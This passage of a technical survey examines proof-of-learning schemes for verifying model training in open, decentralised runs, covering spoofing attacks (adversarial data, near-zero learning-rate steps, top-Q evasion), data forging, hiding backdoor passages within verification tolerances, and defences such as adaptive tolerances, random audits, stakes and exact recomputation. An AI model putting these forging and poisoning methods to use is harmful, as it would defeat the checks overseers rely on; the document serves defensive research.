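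How to set the tolerance well is still unsolved. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, a later paper from much of the same group, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) criticise the use of one fixed tolerance because it assumes that honest errors behave the same way throughout training. They prove that a smallest sufficient tolerance exists for any share of honest steps the verifier wants to accept, but nobody knows how to calculate it because the noise depends on the hardware and software. That tolerance may also be loose enough to let in forgeries, in which case no setting can both accept the desired share of honest steps and keep forgeries out.

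Small error rates also add up over many checks. An honest prover who passes each check 99.9 percent of the time would pass 200 checks in a row only 82 percent of the time.

### Why the verifier checks the largest changes

Honest training usually moves the weights in small steps, because large ones make it unstable. Someone who joins two unrelated stretches of training has to cover the gap between their weights in one large step.

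Jia and colleagues tested this by forging a training record for a stolen model. They trained the model for one more epoch, trained a second model from a random start for a short time, and presented the two records as one. Every step in the combined record was genuine except the jump between the two parts, which was about as long as the distance between unrelated models and much larger than any of the others. Checking the largest step in each of the 200 epochs would find the jump, while checking 200 steps at random would find it about once in 390 attempts.

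A prover who knows $Q$ can evade this rule by taking $Q$ genuine steps with a huge learning rate in every epoch, so that the verifier uses all its checks on them. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest a larger $Q$, additional random checks, or watching for the drop in accuracy that such steps would probably cause.

### The security argument

Jia and colleagues call a proof a dishonest spoof if it passes verification but took less computation to produce than honest training. They consider four kinds of spoof.

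| Spoof | What the thief submits | Why they expect it to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining-based | An exact copy of the original record, made by training again | Noise makes an exact repeat practically impossible |
| Stochastic | A different valid record that ends in the same weights | Working backwards from the final weights costs at least as much as training |
| Structurally correct | A record in the right format that contains invalid steps | The invalid steps are among the largest |
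| Distillation-based | A valid record for a slightly altered copy of the model | The record starts from the stolen weights, which have no proof of their own |

The argument against these spoofs rests on several premises, and some have much better support than others.

The first is that randomness accumulates. Jia and colleagues write each training step with a noise term $z_t$:

$$W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta\,\nabla L_t + z_t$$

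Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\nabla L_t$ is the gradient. They prove that the entropy of training, a measure of how many different paths it could take, grows in proportion to the number of steps, so the number of likely paths grows exponentially. The proof assumes that the noise is independent and has the same distribution at every step. The result implies that a thief is very unlikely to recreate the original record by luck, but it does not rule out constructing a different one. If all machines gave identical results, there would be no noise and the theorem would offer no protection. The record would then be safe only as long as the batch order and the random starting point stayed secret.

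The next premise is that running training backwards costs at least as much as running it forwards. To undo one step, a thief who knows $W_t$ has to find a $W_{t-1}$ that satisfies

$$W_{t-1} - W_t - \eta\,\nabla L(W_{t-1}) = 0$$

Testing even one guess requires computing a gradient, which is most of the work in a training step. In the experiments, the solver needed at least about ten times as many gradient computations as training did. A thief could try to save work by taking fewer and longer backward steps, but when Jia and colleagues reversed 50 steps of a small network that reads handwritten digits, the errors grew quickly at learning rates above 0.0001. That evidence comes from a tiny model, and they state the general claim only as a conjecture about one family of methods, numerical root-finding. They prove that the backward process is at least as random as the forward one, but that result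 concerns the number of possible paths, not the computation needed to find one.

The thief's backward path also has to arrive at weights that look random. Jia and colleagues reversed 50 training steps of their image classifiers, and the resulting weights clearly failed a statistical test for randomness. The test is sensitive enough that ResNet-20 failed it after an average of seven steps of ordinary training, when its accuracy was 10.5 percent, compared with 10 percent for guessing.

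Finally, the argument assumes that a thief must work either forwards from a starting point or backwards from the final weights. Jia and colleagues consider these the only realistic options but do not prove it. Later researchers found spoofs that take much less computation than training, and the next section describes them.

Fang and colleagues reduce the security of proof-of-learning to three assumptions. The first, reproducibility, is that honest steps can be repeated within a known error, and experiments support it for short intervals. The second, representativeness, is that if the checked steps are valid, so are the rest. The third is that nobody who starts from the final weights can make a valid record with less computation than honest training takes. The last two are unproven. Proving the third would require knowing whether a set of final weights can be reached by only one training path,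 which is an open question in the theory of deep learning.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

A record that passes the check might seem to establish any of these claims:

- **Someone spent the compute.** This follows only if cheapness holds. It also does not identify who did the work, since a contributor could submit a record that a friend's machines produced.
- **This model came from this record.** Repeating an interval ties two checkpoints together. The intervals that nobody repeated are covered only by representativeness.
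- **No other record leads to this model.** The entropy theorem does not support this, because it says nothing about how many paths end at the same weights. A tolerance also makes the claim false in the strict sense. If a prover changes one example among millions, the results will usually stay within the tolerance, so both versions of the record would pass.

An organiser who pays for work mainly needs the first claim, and a company that wants to know how a contributor made an update needs the second. A regulator who wants to know what data went into a model needs something close to the third.

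### What a record would weigh in an open run

An open run makes parts of the scheme easier. In Covenant-72B, every contributor started each round from the same public weights, so a validator would not need to check that the starting weights were random. The run also assigned the training text. A contributor's record would cover 30 local steps and end with the update it submitted.

The difficulty is the size of the checkpoints. Jia and colleagues halved their storage by using two bytes per parameter. At that precision, one copy of the 72.7 billion weights takes about 145 gigabytes. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, points out that a checkpoint should also include the state of an optimiser such as Adam. AdamW keeps two extra numbers for each parameter, which triples the size. The table gives totals for all 6,190 rounds, using the average of 24.4 active contributors.

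| What the run would store | Total size |
|---|---|
| The shared model, once per round | 0.9 petabytes |
| Each contributor's weights, once per round | 22 petabytes |
| Each contributor's weights, every three steps | 220 petabytes |
| The same, with AdamW's state | 660 petabytes |

Anyone could rebuild the shared model from the starting weights and the roughly 210 terabytes of selected updates, so it does not need its own log. The contributors' own checkpoints would need to be logged, because the compressed updates do not contain them.

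Contributors could keep these checkpoints on their own disks and delete them once the validator's time to request them had passed. At the end of each round, a contributor would publish a hash of every checkpoint, and the validator would then request one interval at random. The hashes would stop the contributor from rewriting the checkpoints after learning which interval was chosen. Ten checkpoints with AdamW's state take up 4.4 terabytes per round.

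Storing hashes instead of checkpoints, which Jia and colleagues considered, does not work because the verifier's recomputed weights always differ slightly from the prover's, and even the smallest difference produces a completely different hash.

Upload time would limit checking more than computation would. Eight B200s could repeat three steps in about two minutes, but the validator would need the full state at the start of the interval and the weights at the end, about 580 gigabytes in all. At 110 megabytes per second, the likely upload speed in Covenant-72B, a contributor would take nearly an hour and a half to send them, or about four rounds. To check the submitted update as well as the steps, the validator would also need the contributor's error-feedback buffer, which adds one number per parameter.

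Validators could therefore check each contributor only occasionally, and the penalty for failing would have to be large enough to deter cheating between checks. A contributor who invented half of its intervals would have a 50 percent chance of being caught at each check and a 97 percent chance over five. Selecting intervals at random would be better than picking those with the largest changes, which would probably help little because AdamW tends to keep steps within one round at a similar size.

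When a run splits the model across machines, each machine's record is much smaller. Four of Pluralis-8B's 32 layers take about 2 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. But Avraham and colleagues designed the system so that outside contributors never hold the complete weights, which means none of them could log a full training run. A validator repeating one machine's steps would also need the activations and gradients that other machines had sent it, and would have to establish that they were authentic.

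### Training records for regulators

Shavit proposed a way for governments to check whether a company or another country was following rules on large training runs, such as limits on compute or on the kinds of data. AI chips would occasionally save a copy of the part of the model in their memory. The developer would then have to supply a transcript of the data, settings and checkpoints that accounts for the saved weights. He calls this problem proof-of-training-transcript.

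Jia and colleagues' thief wants to avoid the work of training, so a fake record that takes as much compute as real training is harmless to the scheme. Shavit's developer, by contrast, has already trained the model, has the true record, and wants to hide what is in it. A developer who broke the rules might gladly spend that compute again to avoid discovery, so even a proof that faking a record takes as much compute as training would not protect a regulator.

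Shavit sets a harder target. Producing a false transcript that passes should require a very large amount of computation, while checking a transcript should still require little. He leaves finding such a protocol as an open problem but suggests two measures that would help. Developers could commit to their data and settings before training, when they cannot yet know which weights the chips will save. Inspectors could keep some of their tests secret, so that a developer would not know every test a false transcript had to pass.

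Choi and colleagues turned the idea of committing in advance into a concrete method. The developer must compute the random seed for the run from the training data itself:

$$s = H\big(H(d_1) \circ H(d_2) \circ \dots \circ H(d_a) \circ s_{\text{rand}}\big)$$

$H$ is a hash function, $d_1$ to $d_a$ are the training examples, $\circ$ joins the hashes end to end, and $s_{\text{rand}}$ is a short number that the developer may choose. The seed fixes both the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one example changes both completely, so a developer can't keep adjusting the dataset until a false record fits the finished model.

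Choi and colleagues also found a way to check, with little compute, whether a checkpoint came from the data in the record. Like Gauntlet's assigned-data test, it relies on a model's advantage on text it has just trained on, which fades as training continues. They trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model on about 8.8 billion tokens and compared its loss on each segment of the data at successive checkpoints. The advantage was usually largest at the checkpoint immediately after the segment. Testing 1 percent of the data was enough to reveal when they had secretly skipped part of a segment. They estimate that these tests use 1.3 percent as much compute as the original training, not counting any segments that the verifier decides to repeat.

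The test can't detect text that the developer leaves out of the record, because the verifier doesn't know what to look for. When Choi and colleagues secretly added 50 percent more web text, or 5 percent computer code, to one segment, the test showed nothing unusual. But the weights moved noticeably farther than in neighbouring segments, and repeating the segment exposed the addition. They say that a modest amount of extra data in a few segments would escape detection, and that the method cannot yet detect backdoors.

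In an open run, a contributor planting a backdoor is in much the same position as Shavit's developer. It can do all of its assigned training and also train on a few poisoned passages, so increasing the computation needed for forgery does not deter it. The organiser already chooses the starting weights and the assigned text, which removes much of the freedom that Choi and colleagues' seed is meant to restrict. But repeating the recorded steps would reveal the extra passages only if they had moved the weights farther than the tolerance allows.

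## Spoofing attacks on proof-of-learning

A tolerance wide enough to hide a few extra passages can also hide steps in which almost no training took place. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2021), published the same year as Jia and colleagues' scheme, used this weakness to forge training records that passed the check and took less computation to produce than honest training.

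Zhang and colleagues assume an attacker who has stolen a finished model and has the training data, but does not know the original starting weights or batch order. The attacker may alter the data, and the verifier has no copy of its own to compare it with. They give the example of two hospitals that share data. One trains a good diagnostic model and the other claims to have made it, and an outside judge does not know what the original data looked like.

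### Fitting the data to invented checkpoints

Zhang and colleagues adapt adversarial examples, which are inputs changed very slightly to make a model answer wrongly. They change training images to control how a training step on them moves the weights instead.

The simplest version, Attack I, trains normally for a short time from a random start, then tries to alter one batch of images so that a single training step on it leads to the stolen weights. The attack failed on CIFAR-10. After about as much computing time as honest training, the mismatch in the forged record was still 0.28 of the distance between unrelated models, compared with 0.03 for an honest record.

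Attack II avoids the long jump.

1. **Invent a start.** The attacker draws random values from the distribution that honest training would start from. It puts the largest value where the stolen model has its largest weight, the second largest where the model has its second largest, and so on. The values still follow the right distribution, but their arrangement brings them close to the stolen weights.
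2. **Invent the checkpoints.** The attacker divides the gap between the start and the stolen weights into equal parts, so small that neighbouring checkpoints are less than the tolerance $\delta$ apart.
3. **Alter the data.** For each step, the attacker takes a batch of real images $X$ with labels $y$ and searches for a small change $R$ that minimises

$$d\big(\nabla_W L(f_W(X+R),\, y),\, 0\big) + d(R, 0)$$

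   The first term is the size of the gradient, and the second keeps the images looking normal.

4. **Complete the record.** The attacker adds hashes of the altered images.

When the verifier repeats the steps, the gradients are nearly zero and the weights barely move. The result stays close to the earlier checkpoint, which is within $\delta$ of the later one, so the interval passes.

On CIFAR-10, about ten adjustments to a batch cut the squared length of the gradient from 61 to 0.12, and the altered images looked the same as the originals. A variant, Attack III, adjusts all 100 batches between two checkpoints together. In theory this cuts the work a hundredfold, but the batches did not all fit in the processor's memory at once, so the actual saving was smaller.

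Each fake step took 31 gradient computations, compared with one for an honest step, so the attacker saves work only by submitting a much shorter record. The record still needs enough steps to pass the check, but few enough that forging it is faster than training. The table gives the ranges in which the attacks succeeded. The lowest forging time is an estimate relative to honest training, and assumes that time is proportional to the number of fake steps.

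| Model and images | Honest steps | Fake steps, Attack II | Lowest cost | Fake steps, Attack III | Lowest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 78,000 | 1,000–4,000 | 25% | 1,000–6,000 | 17% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 78,000 | 1,300–1,700 | 76% | 1,500–4,000 | 38% |
| ResNet-18, ten classes of ImageNet | 20,200 | 500–3,000 | 17% | 500–18,000 | 3% |

The attacker could also make the accuracy of the forged checkpoints rise much as it does in honest training. The attack worked with a half of CIFAR-10 that the honest trainer had not used. It took less time on the weakest of four processors than honest training took on the strongest.

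An attacker using Attack II first chooses the whole path of weights and then looks for data that seems to justify it. The original security argument covered only attackers who train forwards or work backwards from the final weights.

### Steps that go nowhere

Fang and colleagues agreed that the scheme was insecure but found these attacks unconvincing. They also could not get Attack I to work, and they think it unlikely to succeed because the attacker has too little to adjust. They compare the 3,072 values in one CIFAR-10 image, each a whole number from 0 to 255, with the roughly 270,000 weights that a training step changes in ResNet-20. But a batch of 128 images has about 393,000 values, so counting alone does not rule out the attack for this small model. The two teams' failed attempts are better evidence against it.

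Fang and colleagues found that Attack II depends on loose settings. For CIFAR-100, Zhang and colleagues left 100 steps between checkpoints and used a tolerance of 0.1. When Fang and colleagues cut both by a factor of ten, the attack no longer converged. The verifier should choose these settings, and could block the attack by requiring more frequent checkpoints.

The two teams also disagree about how much computation the attack takes. To adjust the images, the attacker needs the gradient of a gradient, which Fang and colleagues found takes more than 20 times as long to compute as an ordinary gradient. With ten adjustments per step, their figures imply that a fake step takes about 144 times as much work as an honest one, rather than 31. A forged CIFAR-10 record would then save work only if it had fewer than about 540 steps, but Zhang and colleagues needed at least 1,000. This estimate conflicts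 with the running times that Zhang and colleagues measured.

Fang and colleagues' infinitesimal update attack avoids the heavy computation. The attacker places checkpoints on a straight line between made-up initial weights and the stolen weights, then records a learning rate close to zero. Each update is the learning rate times the gradient, so the weights hardly move, even if the data is random.

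Independently trained copies of ResNet-20 are about 71.5 units apart, and Fang and colleagues used a tolerance of 0.008 of that distance, or 0.57 units. Suppose the invented starting weights are 57 units from the stolen weights, and the attacker divides the line between them into 200 intervals of 0.285 units. The verifier loads a checkpoint, repeats the recorded steps with the tiny learning rate, and moves perhaps 0.001 units. Its result is at most 0.286 units from the next checkpoint, which is within the tolerance, so all 200 intervals pass even though the attacker did no training.

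In the experiments, the attack passed verification even when the verifier reran every training interval. Fang and colleagues estimate that the attack needs at most one forward pass (running the model once on a batch) per interval. Honest training over a 100-step interval would take about as much compute as 300 forward passes.

The scheme assumes both that honest steps land within the tolerance and that any step within the tolerance is honest. This attack targets only the second assumption.

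*Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) points out that the attacker has to know the tolerance in advance and that a tiny learning rate might look suspicious. The attacker can allow for an unknown tolerance by using more checkpoints, but the record has to include the learning rate, so a verifier can see it.

### Choosing which steps the verifier sees

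In their other attack, blindfold top-Q, Fang and colleagues targeted the rule that the verifier recomputes only the $Q$ largest updates in each epoch. Jia and colleagues had foreseen this danger.

1. The attacker invents one checkpoint per epoch on a straight line to the stolen weights.
2. From each of these, it takes $Q$ genuine intervals of training with a large learning rate, which produce the epoch's largest changes.
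3. It fills the rest of the epoch with interpolated checkpoints that change less.

With $Q = 5$, the verifier checked only the genuine steps and missed the invented ones. If the record has a checkpoint after every step, five of the 390 steps in an epoch, or 1.3 percent of the training, are genuine.

This attack breaks the assumption that the checked steps are representative of the rest. Fang and colleagues argue that no rule based on the size of each change separately can guarantee a representative choice. A good rule would have to account for how the steps depend on one another, and nobody knows how to construct one.

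### What the attackers could not do

The successful attacks all contain invalid steps that a flawed check accepts. A stronger attack would use a record whose steps are all valid but which took less total work to produce than honest training. Fang and colleagues tried three ways to construct such a record, and all three failed.

They first tried reordering the data. They measured whether a step on any single training image would bring a new model closer to the stolen weights. None did, at the start or after 200 epochs of training. A batch's gradient is the average of its images' gradients, so reordering the images is unlikely to help. They then created artificial data, but steps that brought the model closer to the stolen weights tended to raise its training loss, and steps that lowered the loss tended to move it further away. Finally, they gave the attacker control of the optimiser. The distance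 shrank steadily but was still large after as much work as honest training requires.

Fang and colleagues conclude that valid forgeries requiring much less computation than honest training probably do not exist at present, but they cannot prove it. They do show that honest training is unlikely to produce one by luck. If the computation used by honest runs has a standard deviation of 5 percent of the average, their bound implies that a thief would have to train at least 109 times to have a two-thirds chance of getting a run that uses half the average.

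A provably secure scheme would need an exact model of hardware noise and proofs of the two unproven assumptions, representativeness and cheapness. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody can build one without a better theory of how neural networks train. They recommend relying on cryptography and making provers commit to all of their data before submitting the record.

### Better checks

Fang and colleagues' repair for the near-zero steps is a tolerance that depends on how far the weights moved:

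$$\delta = \alpha \cdot \min\big(\|g\|,\, \|g'\|\big)$$

Here $g$ is the change in the record and $g'$ is the change the verifier obtained. In the example above, $g'$ is 0.001 units long, so the tolerance shrinks to 0.001 (with $\alpha = 1$) and the forged interval, which is off by about 0.285, fails. An honest interval that moves 3 units and is off by 0.07 still passes. The measure that Choi and colleagues use also separates the two, with scores of about 1.99 out of a possible 2 for the forged interval and 0.02 for the honest one.

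With $\alpha = 1$, the rule rejected every attack that Fang and colleagues tested and accepted honest training with a learning rate 100 times smaller than normal. But the rule is loose, because it accepts any recorded change that points less than 60 degrees away from the verifier's and has a similar length. Setting $\alpha$ to 0.1 would narrow the angle to about 6 degrees, if the noise in honest training were small enough to pass the stricter rule.

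Choi and colleagues defend against the altered images by deriving the random seed from the training data. The attacker has to know the weights at a given step to work out how to alter the images for that step, but any alteration changes the seed and therefore those weights. They note that this would not stop data that pushed any model in a chosen direction, but nobody has found a way to make such data.

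Choi and colleagues' memorisation test also catches interpolated checkpoints without repeating any training. They trained a GPT-2 model up to the fifth checkpoint and faked the rest by interpolating to a final one. By choosing the interpolation points carefully, they could hide any irregularity in the loss on unseen text, but the fake checkpoints did not do especially well on the text they had supposedly just been trained on. An attacker could briefly train each fake checkpoint on the right text, though Choi and colleagues expect the extra movement of the weights to be noticeable.

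### Forging the data in a genuine record

Data forging instead aims to hide some of the data a model was trained on, perhaps because it was private or under copyright. The developer did train the model and keeps the true checkpoints, but replaces the listed batches with others that give nearly the same gradients. Earlier researchers did this by drawing many random batches from the permitted data and keeping the one whose training step came closest to the original.

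Suliman and colleagues asked whether a verifier could mistake the remaining error for hardware noise. They trained four small models, from 1,601 to 5.7 million parameters, and repeated the training steps ten times. With 32-bit numbers, honest repeats differed by at most about one millionth in Euclidean distance. When they replaced whole batches, the forging error was at least 10,000 times larger than this noise, so a careful verifier would have detected it easily.

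The margin shrinks when the forger replaces only one example in a large batch, because the others dilute its effect. The error was especially small if the model already predicted the replaced example well, since such an example hardly affects the gradient. The margin also shrinks when training uses bfloat16, a less precise 16-bit format that makes honest repeats noisier. With bfloat16, even replacing whole batches gave errors only about 100 times the noise. When Suliman and colleagues replaced one example in 100, the error was sometimes no larger than the noise, though at other points in the same run it was far larger.

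Setting the tolerance is also difficult. A verifier that measures noise of $10^{-8}$ on its own RTX 4090 and uses that as the limit would reject an honest developer who used a Tesla V100, because Suliman and colleagues found differences of up to $10^{-6}$ between the two processors. Raising the limit to $10^{-6}$ would also allow a forger errors of that size.

Suliman and colleagues also looked for forgeries with no error. They proved that, in fully connected networks, two different single examples never give the same gradient. Two different batches can give exactly the same gradient if the batch is large enough relative to the network's first layer, but the forged examples generally contain invalid pixel values. They suspect that finding a batch with only valid pixel values takes an infeasible amount of computation.

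### Repairs proposed since 2024

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists two unsolved problems in proof-of-learning: making it practical for very large training runs and making it resist forgeries that take little compute. Several later proposals address the second problem, mostly by removing a choice that the forger could make.

- **The batches.** *zkUnlearner* (2025), which concerns proofs that a developer has removed data from a model, selects batches with a verifiable random function. The developer cannot steer the selection, and others can confirm it. This stops a developer from picking convenient examples but not from changing what an example contains. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) analyses a forger who takes the batch as given and replaces one example in it or all of them, so for that forger the way the batch was drawn makes no difference.
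- **The tolerance.** In *SEDULity* (2025), a blockchain design, the trainer publishes the weights at the start of each stage and a hash of the weights at the end. Verifiers repeat randomly chosen stages and compare hashes. If a trainer faked 10 of 100 stages and five verifiers each repeated three, they would catch it about 80 percent of the time. Near-zero steps gain nothing here, because there is no tolerance to hide in, but every honest machine has to produce identical results.
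- **The record itself.** *PoLO* (2025) replaces the training record with a chain of watermarks, which are hidden patterns in the weights. Its developers report that checking takes 1.5 to 10 percent of the computation that older methods need, and that forgers must either spend about as much as honest training or end up with a worse model. Their evidence includes tests against two forgery attacks of their own. The verifier never sees the training data, so the method probably could not tell an organiser whether a contributor had used its assigned text.
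- **The untrusted trainer.** *Training Witnesses* (2026) places a separate program beside the trainer to produce a public record that anyone can check by hashing. The chance of cheating successfully depends on how much computation that program spends. The verifier has to know the full starting state of the training.

Near-zero steps also appear outside proof-of-learning. *DeRelayL* (2026) describes a system in which participants take turns training a model and a network checks only how well each version performs. A lazy participant can add a little random noise to the model it receives and pass the check with almost no work. Ranking the participants helps, but a lazy one can still score well by luck. Gauntlet would usually give such an update a loss score near zero, because it measures improvement rather than the resulting model's quality.

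### How far the attacks reach an open run

*Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification* (2024) classifies forged training records by whether the attacker invents the data or the training algorithm. Zhang and colleagues' attacker invents data, while the near-zero attack falsifies the algorithm's learning rate. In an open run, the organiser can set both the data and the algorithm.

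| Attack | What the attacker has to choose | What an open run can do |
|---|---|---|
| Altered data (Attacks I to III) | The training data and the starting weights | Assign the text and start every round from the shared model |
| Near-zero steps | The learning rate and the starting weights | Prescribe the learning rate and make the tolerance depend on the size of the step |
| A few large genuine steps | The learning rate, with knowledge of which steps count | Pick intervals at random after contributors have committed to their checkpoints |
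| Forged batches | The batches in the record | Compare the record with the assigned text |

Zhang and colleagues say that a verifier who already knows the data can easily defeat their attack by checking the dataset's integrity. Their method also relies on changing pixels by tiny amounts, which has no equivalent in text because tokens are discrete.

A contributor who copied a neighbour's update would therefore struggle to invent a record for it. It could interpolate between the shared model and the neighbour's result, but a validator that repeated any interval with the copier's own assigned text and the prescribed learning rate would get a different result. Under these rules, however, contributors would lose the freedom Gauntlet gives them to improve the recipe, and validators would still have to move the very large checkpoints.

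The tolerance remains a problem because the validator starts each repeat from the contributor's own checkpoint, so a small deviation in one interval carries over into the next without counting against it. Suppose a round has ten intervals, each moving the weights by 1 unit, and the tolerance is 5 percent. A contributor can push 0.05 units in the same direction every time, or 0.5 units in all, and pass even if the validator checks all ten intervals. If any two intervals' honest movements have a cosine similarity of 0.1, the round as a whole moves about 4.4 units, so the hidden push amounts to 11 percent of the update.

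Someone planting a backdoor might need less than that. One poisoned passage among the 192 in each step resembles the case that Suliman and colleagues found hardest to detect, a single replaced example in a noisy 16-bit format. Unlike their forger, the contributor must claim to have used the assigned passage and cannot search for a better match, so its task is harder in that respect. But the models they tested were tiny, and nobody has measured how much difference the poisoned passages would make after several steps of training a language model with billions of parameters.

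Splitting the model between contributors gives a spoofer back some of the freedom that assigned text removes. A machine in a middle stage trains on activations from another contributor's machine, and these are continuous numbers, like pixels. Someone who owns machines in neighbouring stages could alter the activations sent by the first machine until they fit the second machine's fabricated training steps. A validator would then have to repeat the work of both machines, starting from inputs it could trust.

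## Recomputation, trusted hardware and zero-knowledge proofs

A validator needs a tolerance only because honest machines produce slightly different results. If their results were identical, the validator could compare hashes, and a single poisoned passage among thousands would change the hash and fail the check.

Validators can check a prescribed training step exactly in four ways. They can repeat all the work, or repeat a random sample and penalise workers who fail the check. They can give the same job to several workers and investigate only when the results differ. Or they can ask for a cryptographic proof or a signed statement from the processor, so that they don't have to repeat the work.

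### Full repetition and random audits

Repeating every job at least doubles the computation a run needs. Repeating only a sample of the jobs takes far less, but the organiser then has to rely on a penalty to deter cheating in the rest.

Suppose a job costs a contributor $c$, the payment just covers that cost, and the contributor has put down a stake $S$. Validators re-run a fraction $p$ of all jobs, and contributors don't know which. Someone who sends in filler pockets $c$ with probability $1-p$, and loses the stake and the payment with probability $p$. The expected gain is

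$$(1-p)\,c - p\,S$$

which is negative only when

$$S > \frac{c\,(1-p)}{p}$$

The last column applies this to a 21-minute round on eight H100s, which costs about 7 dollars at the INTELLECT-1 rental price of 20 dollars an hour.

| Share of jobs re-run | Smallest stake | Stake for a 7-dollar job |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 times the saving | $693 |
| 5% | 19 times | $133 |
| 10% | 9 times | $63 |
| 50% | Equal to the saving | $7 |

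The same stake deters someone who cheats in every round. With a 5 percent audit rate, that person cheats undetected 19 times on average before the first failed audit, and losing the stake cancels those 19 savings. But the organiser has to hold the stake until the audits finish. If slow uploads make each audit take four rounds, the cheat may collect four more payments, so the stake should be 23 times the saving.

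Honest contributors can lose their stake when an audit fails them by mistake. If a contributor's machine disagreed with the validator's in 1 percent of audits, the contributor would lose its stake about once in 2,000 jobs, or three times in a run as long as Covenant-72B. The calculation also assumes that validators do the audits. Where cheating is rare, a validator who skips them and always reports a pass will nearly always be right.

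### When the attacker wants damage

A saboteur may do all the assigned work and gain nothing from skipping any. If one tampered update is worth $V$ to the saboteur, the stake must exceed $V(1-p)/p$ to deter tampering, and nobody knows $V$. A government or a rival company might treat a stake of a few hundred dollars as a trivial expense.

With 5 percent audits, a single tampered update escapes 95 percent of the time. An attacker who needs 20 tampered rounds has a 36 percent chance of finishing before an audit catches them, and one who needs 50 has an 8 percent chance. Audits are therefore more useful against a backdoor that takes many rounds to plant than against one destructive update.

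By the time an audit fails, the bad update may already be part of the shared model. The organiser can go back to an earlier checkpoint, but loses the training since then. To keep out all bad updates, validators would have to check every update before aggregation, which would again mean repeating all the computation. Even then, they would not catch poison in the assigned text, because an honest validator would reproduce its effect exactly.

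### Disputes between workers

A random audit needs a validator that the organiser trusts, with enough hardware to repeat a job. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) replaces that validator with a referee that needs very little computing power. Most of the researchers work at Gensyn, a company building a network of processors owned by strangers.

1. **Duplicate.** Two or more workers receive the same starting weights, data and settings, and each returns a hash of its result. If the hashes match, the referee accepts the result.
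2. **Find the step.** If the hashes differ, each worker sends hashes of the checkpoints it saved along the way. The referee finds the last one on which they agree. The workers re-run the stretch after it and save more often, until they have narrowed the dispute to one training step.
3. **Find the operation.** A training step is a long list of operations, such as matrix multiplications, in a fixed order. The workers send hashes of the inputs and outputs of each, and the referee finds the first operation on which they differ.
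4. **Decide.** If the workers disagree about which operation belongs there, the referee consults the model's specification. If they disagree about an input, the referee asks which one matches the checkpoint or the earlier operation that both accepted. Only if they agree on the inputs and disagree on the output does the referee run that one operation.

In a job of 10,000 steps, each worker might save 100 checkpoints, one every 100 steps. In a dispute, the workers would re-run one stretch of 100 steps, or 1 percent of the job, and hash every step in it. The referee would then recompute a single operation, which takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model. The workers need more storage for the checkpoints. For a model with 8 billion parameters, 100 copies of the weights take a few terabytes.

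The referee accepts the honest result if at least one worker is honest, but if all of them are dishonest, they can return the same false result and no dispute arises. Sybil attacks make this more likely. If one person holds nine of 24 identities and the organiser assigns workers to jobs at random, that person controls both workers on 13 percent of two-worker jobs and all three on 4 percent of three-worker jobs. Arun and colleagues add that workers who rent machines in the same data centre could suffer the same fault.

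Verde removes the need for a powerful validator that everyone trusts, but it saves no computation compared with full repetition, since two workers each do the whole job. An organiser could combine it with random audits by assigning a second worker to only 5 percent of jobs and requiring a stake to deter cheating in the rest.

### Making different processors agree

Verde works only if honest workers get the same hashes, and normally they don't. Computers round after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. For example, if a machine keeps three significant digits, adding 0.004 to 1.00 gives 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still gives 1.00. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and adding that to 1.00 gives 1.01. Processors with different numbers of cores split long sums differently, so they add in different orders.

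RepOps, the software that Arun and colleagues built for Verde, fixes the order of addition. Each entry in a matrix product is a separate long sum. RepOps lets the processor work on many entries at once but adds the terms within each sum in a prescribed order. All machines then get the same bits, as long as they follow the same standard for floating-point arithmetic (the usual way computers handle numbers with a fractional part).

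Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, let the order of operations vary and remove its effects afterwards. The trainer computes with 64-bit numbers and rounds the results of each layer to 32 bits. Differences between processors are usually far down in the extra digits, so rounding removes them. Occasionally a value lies almost exactly halfway between two 32-bit numbers, and one processor rounds up where another rounds down. The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded in close cases, and anyone who repeats the work copies those choices.

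Their scheme also differs from Verde in that one trainer does the job, and an auditor repeats it only if the client becomes suspicious. The trainer and auditor then use binary search on the hashes of their checkpoints to find where their runs diverged. The client needs at least one honest auditor among those it asks.

| | RepOps | Rounding logs |
|---|---|---|
| Extra training time | 67% on an A100 and 374% on an older T4, for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model | 20–40% for the trainer, 30–70% for the auditor |
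| Extra data | None | About 20 megabytes per step for GPT-2 |
| Largest model trained from scratch | 1 billion parameters | 23 million (an image classifier) |
| Largest model fine-tuned | 8 billion (126% extra time) | 117 million (GPT-2) |
| Processors tested | Four Nvidia models | Three Nvidia models |

The percentages may not be comparable. The rounding-log figures may leave out the time spent on 64-bit arithmetic, which many consumer cards perform far more slowly than 32-bit arithmetic. Arun and colleagues also give inconsistent overheads for large matrix multiplications alone, under 30 percent in one place and 60 to 70 percent on an RTX 3090 in another.

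Neither method is ready for a run like Covenant-72B. RepOps currently handles only 32-bit numbers and one processor per worker, but each Covenant-72B contributor needed about eight. The rounding log grows with the number of tokens. GPT-2 trained on 512 tokens per step, while a Covenant-72B contributor trained on 393,216, so the log would reach about 14 gigabytes per step before counting the larger model's extra layers.

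The log also lets a dishonest trainer choose how to round close cases, and a step with 20 of them allows about a million combinations. Srivastava and colleagues argue that the trainer could not plant an arbitrary backdoor this way, because every combination follows from the correct data and settings, but they leave the question of how much a trainer could achieve to later work.

Exact repetition takes much less extra time when every machine has the same type of processor. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, a proposal from June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang measured the overhead for a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s as 1.6 percent with passages of 2,048 tokens and 8.2 percent with passages of 8,192. An organiser who admitted only one type of processor might therefore get identical results for a few percent more compute. However, this would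 exclude contributors with other processors, and some ways of splitting a model across processors are much harder to make repeatable.

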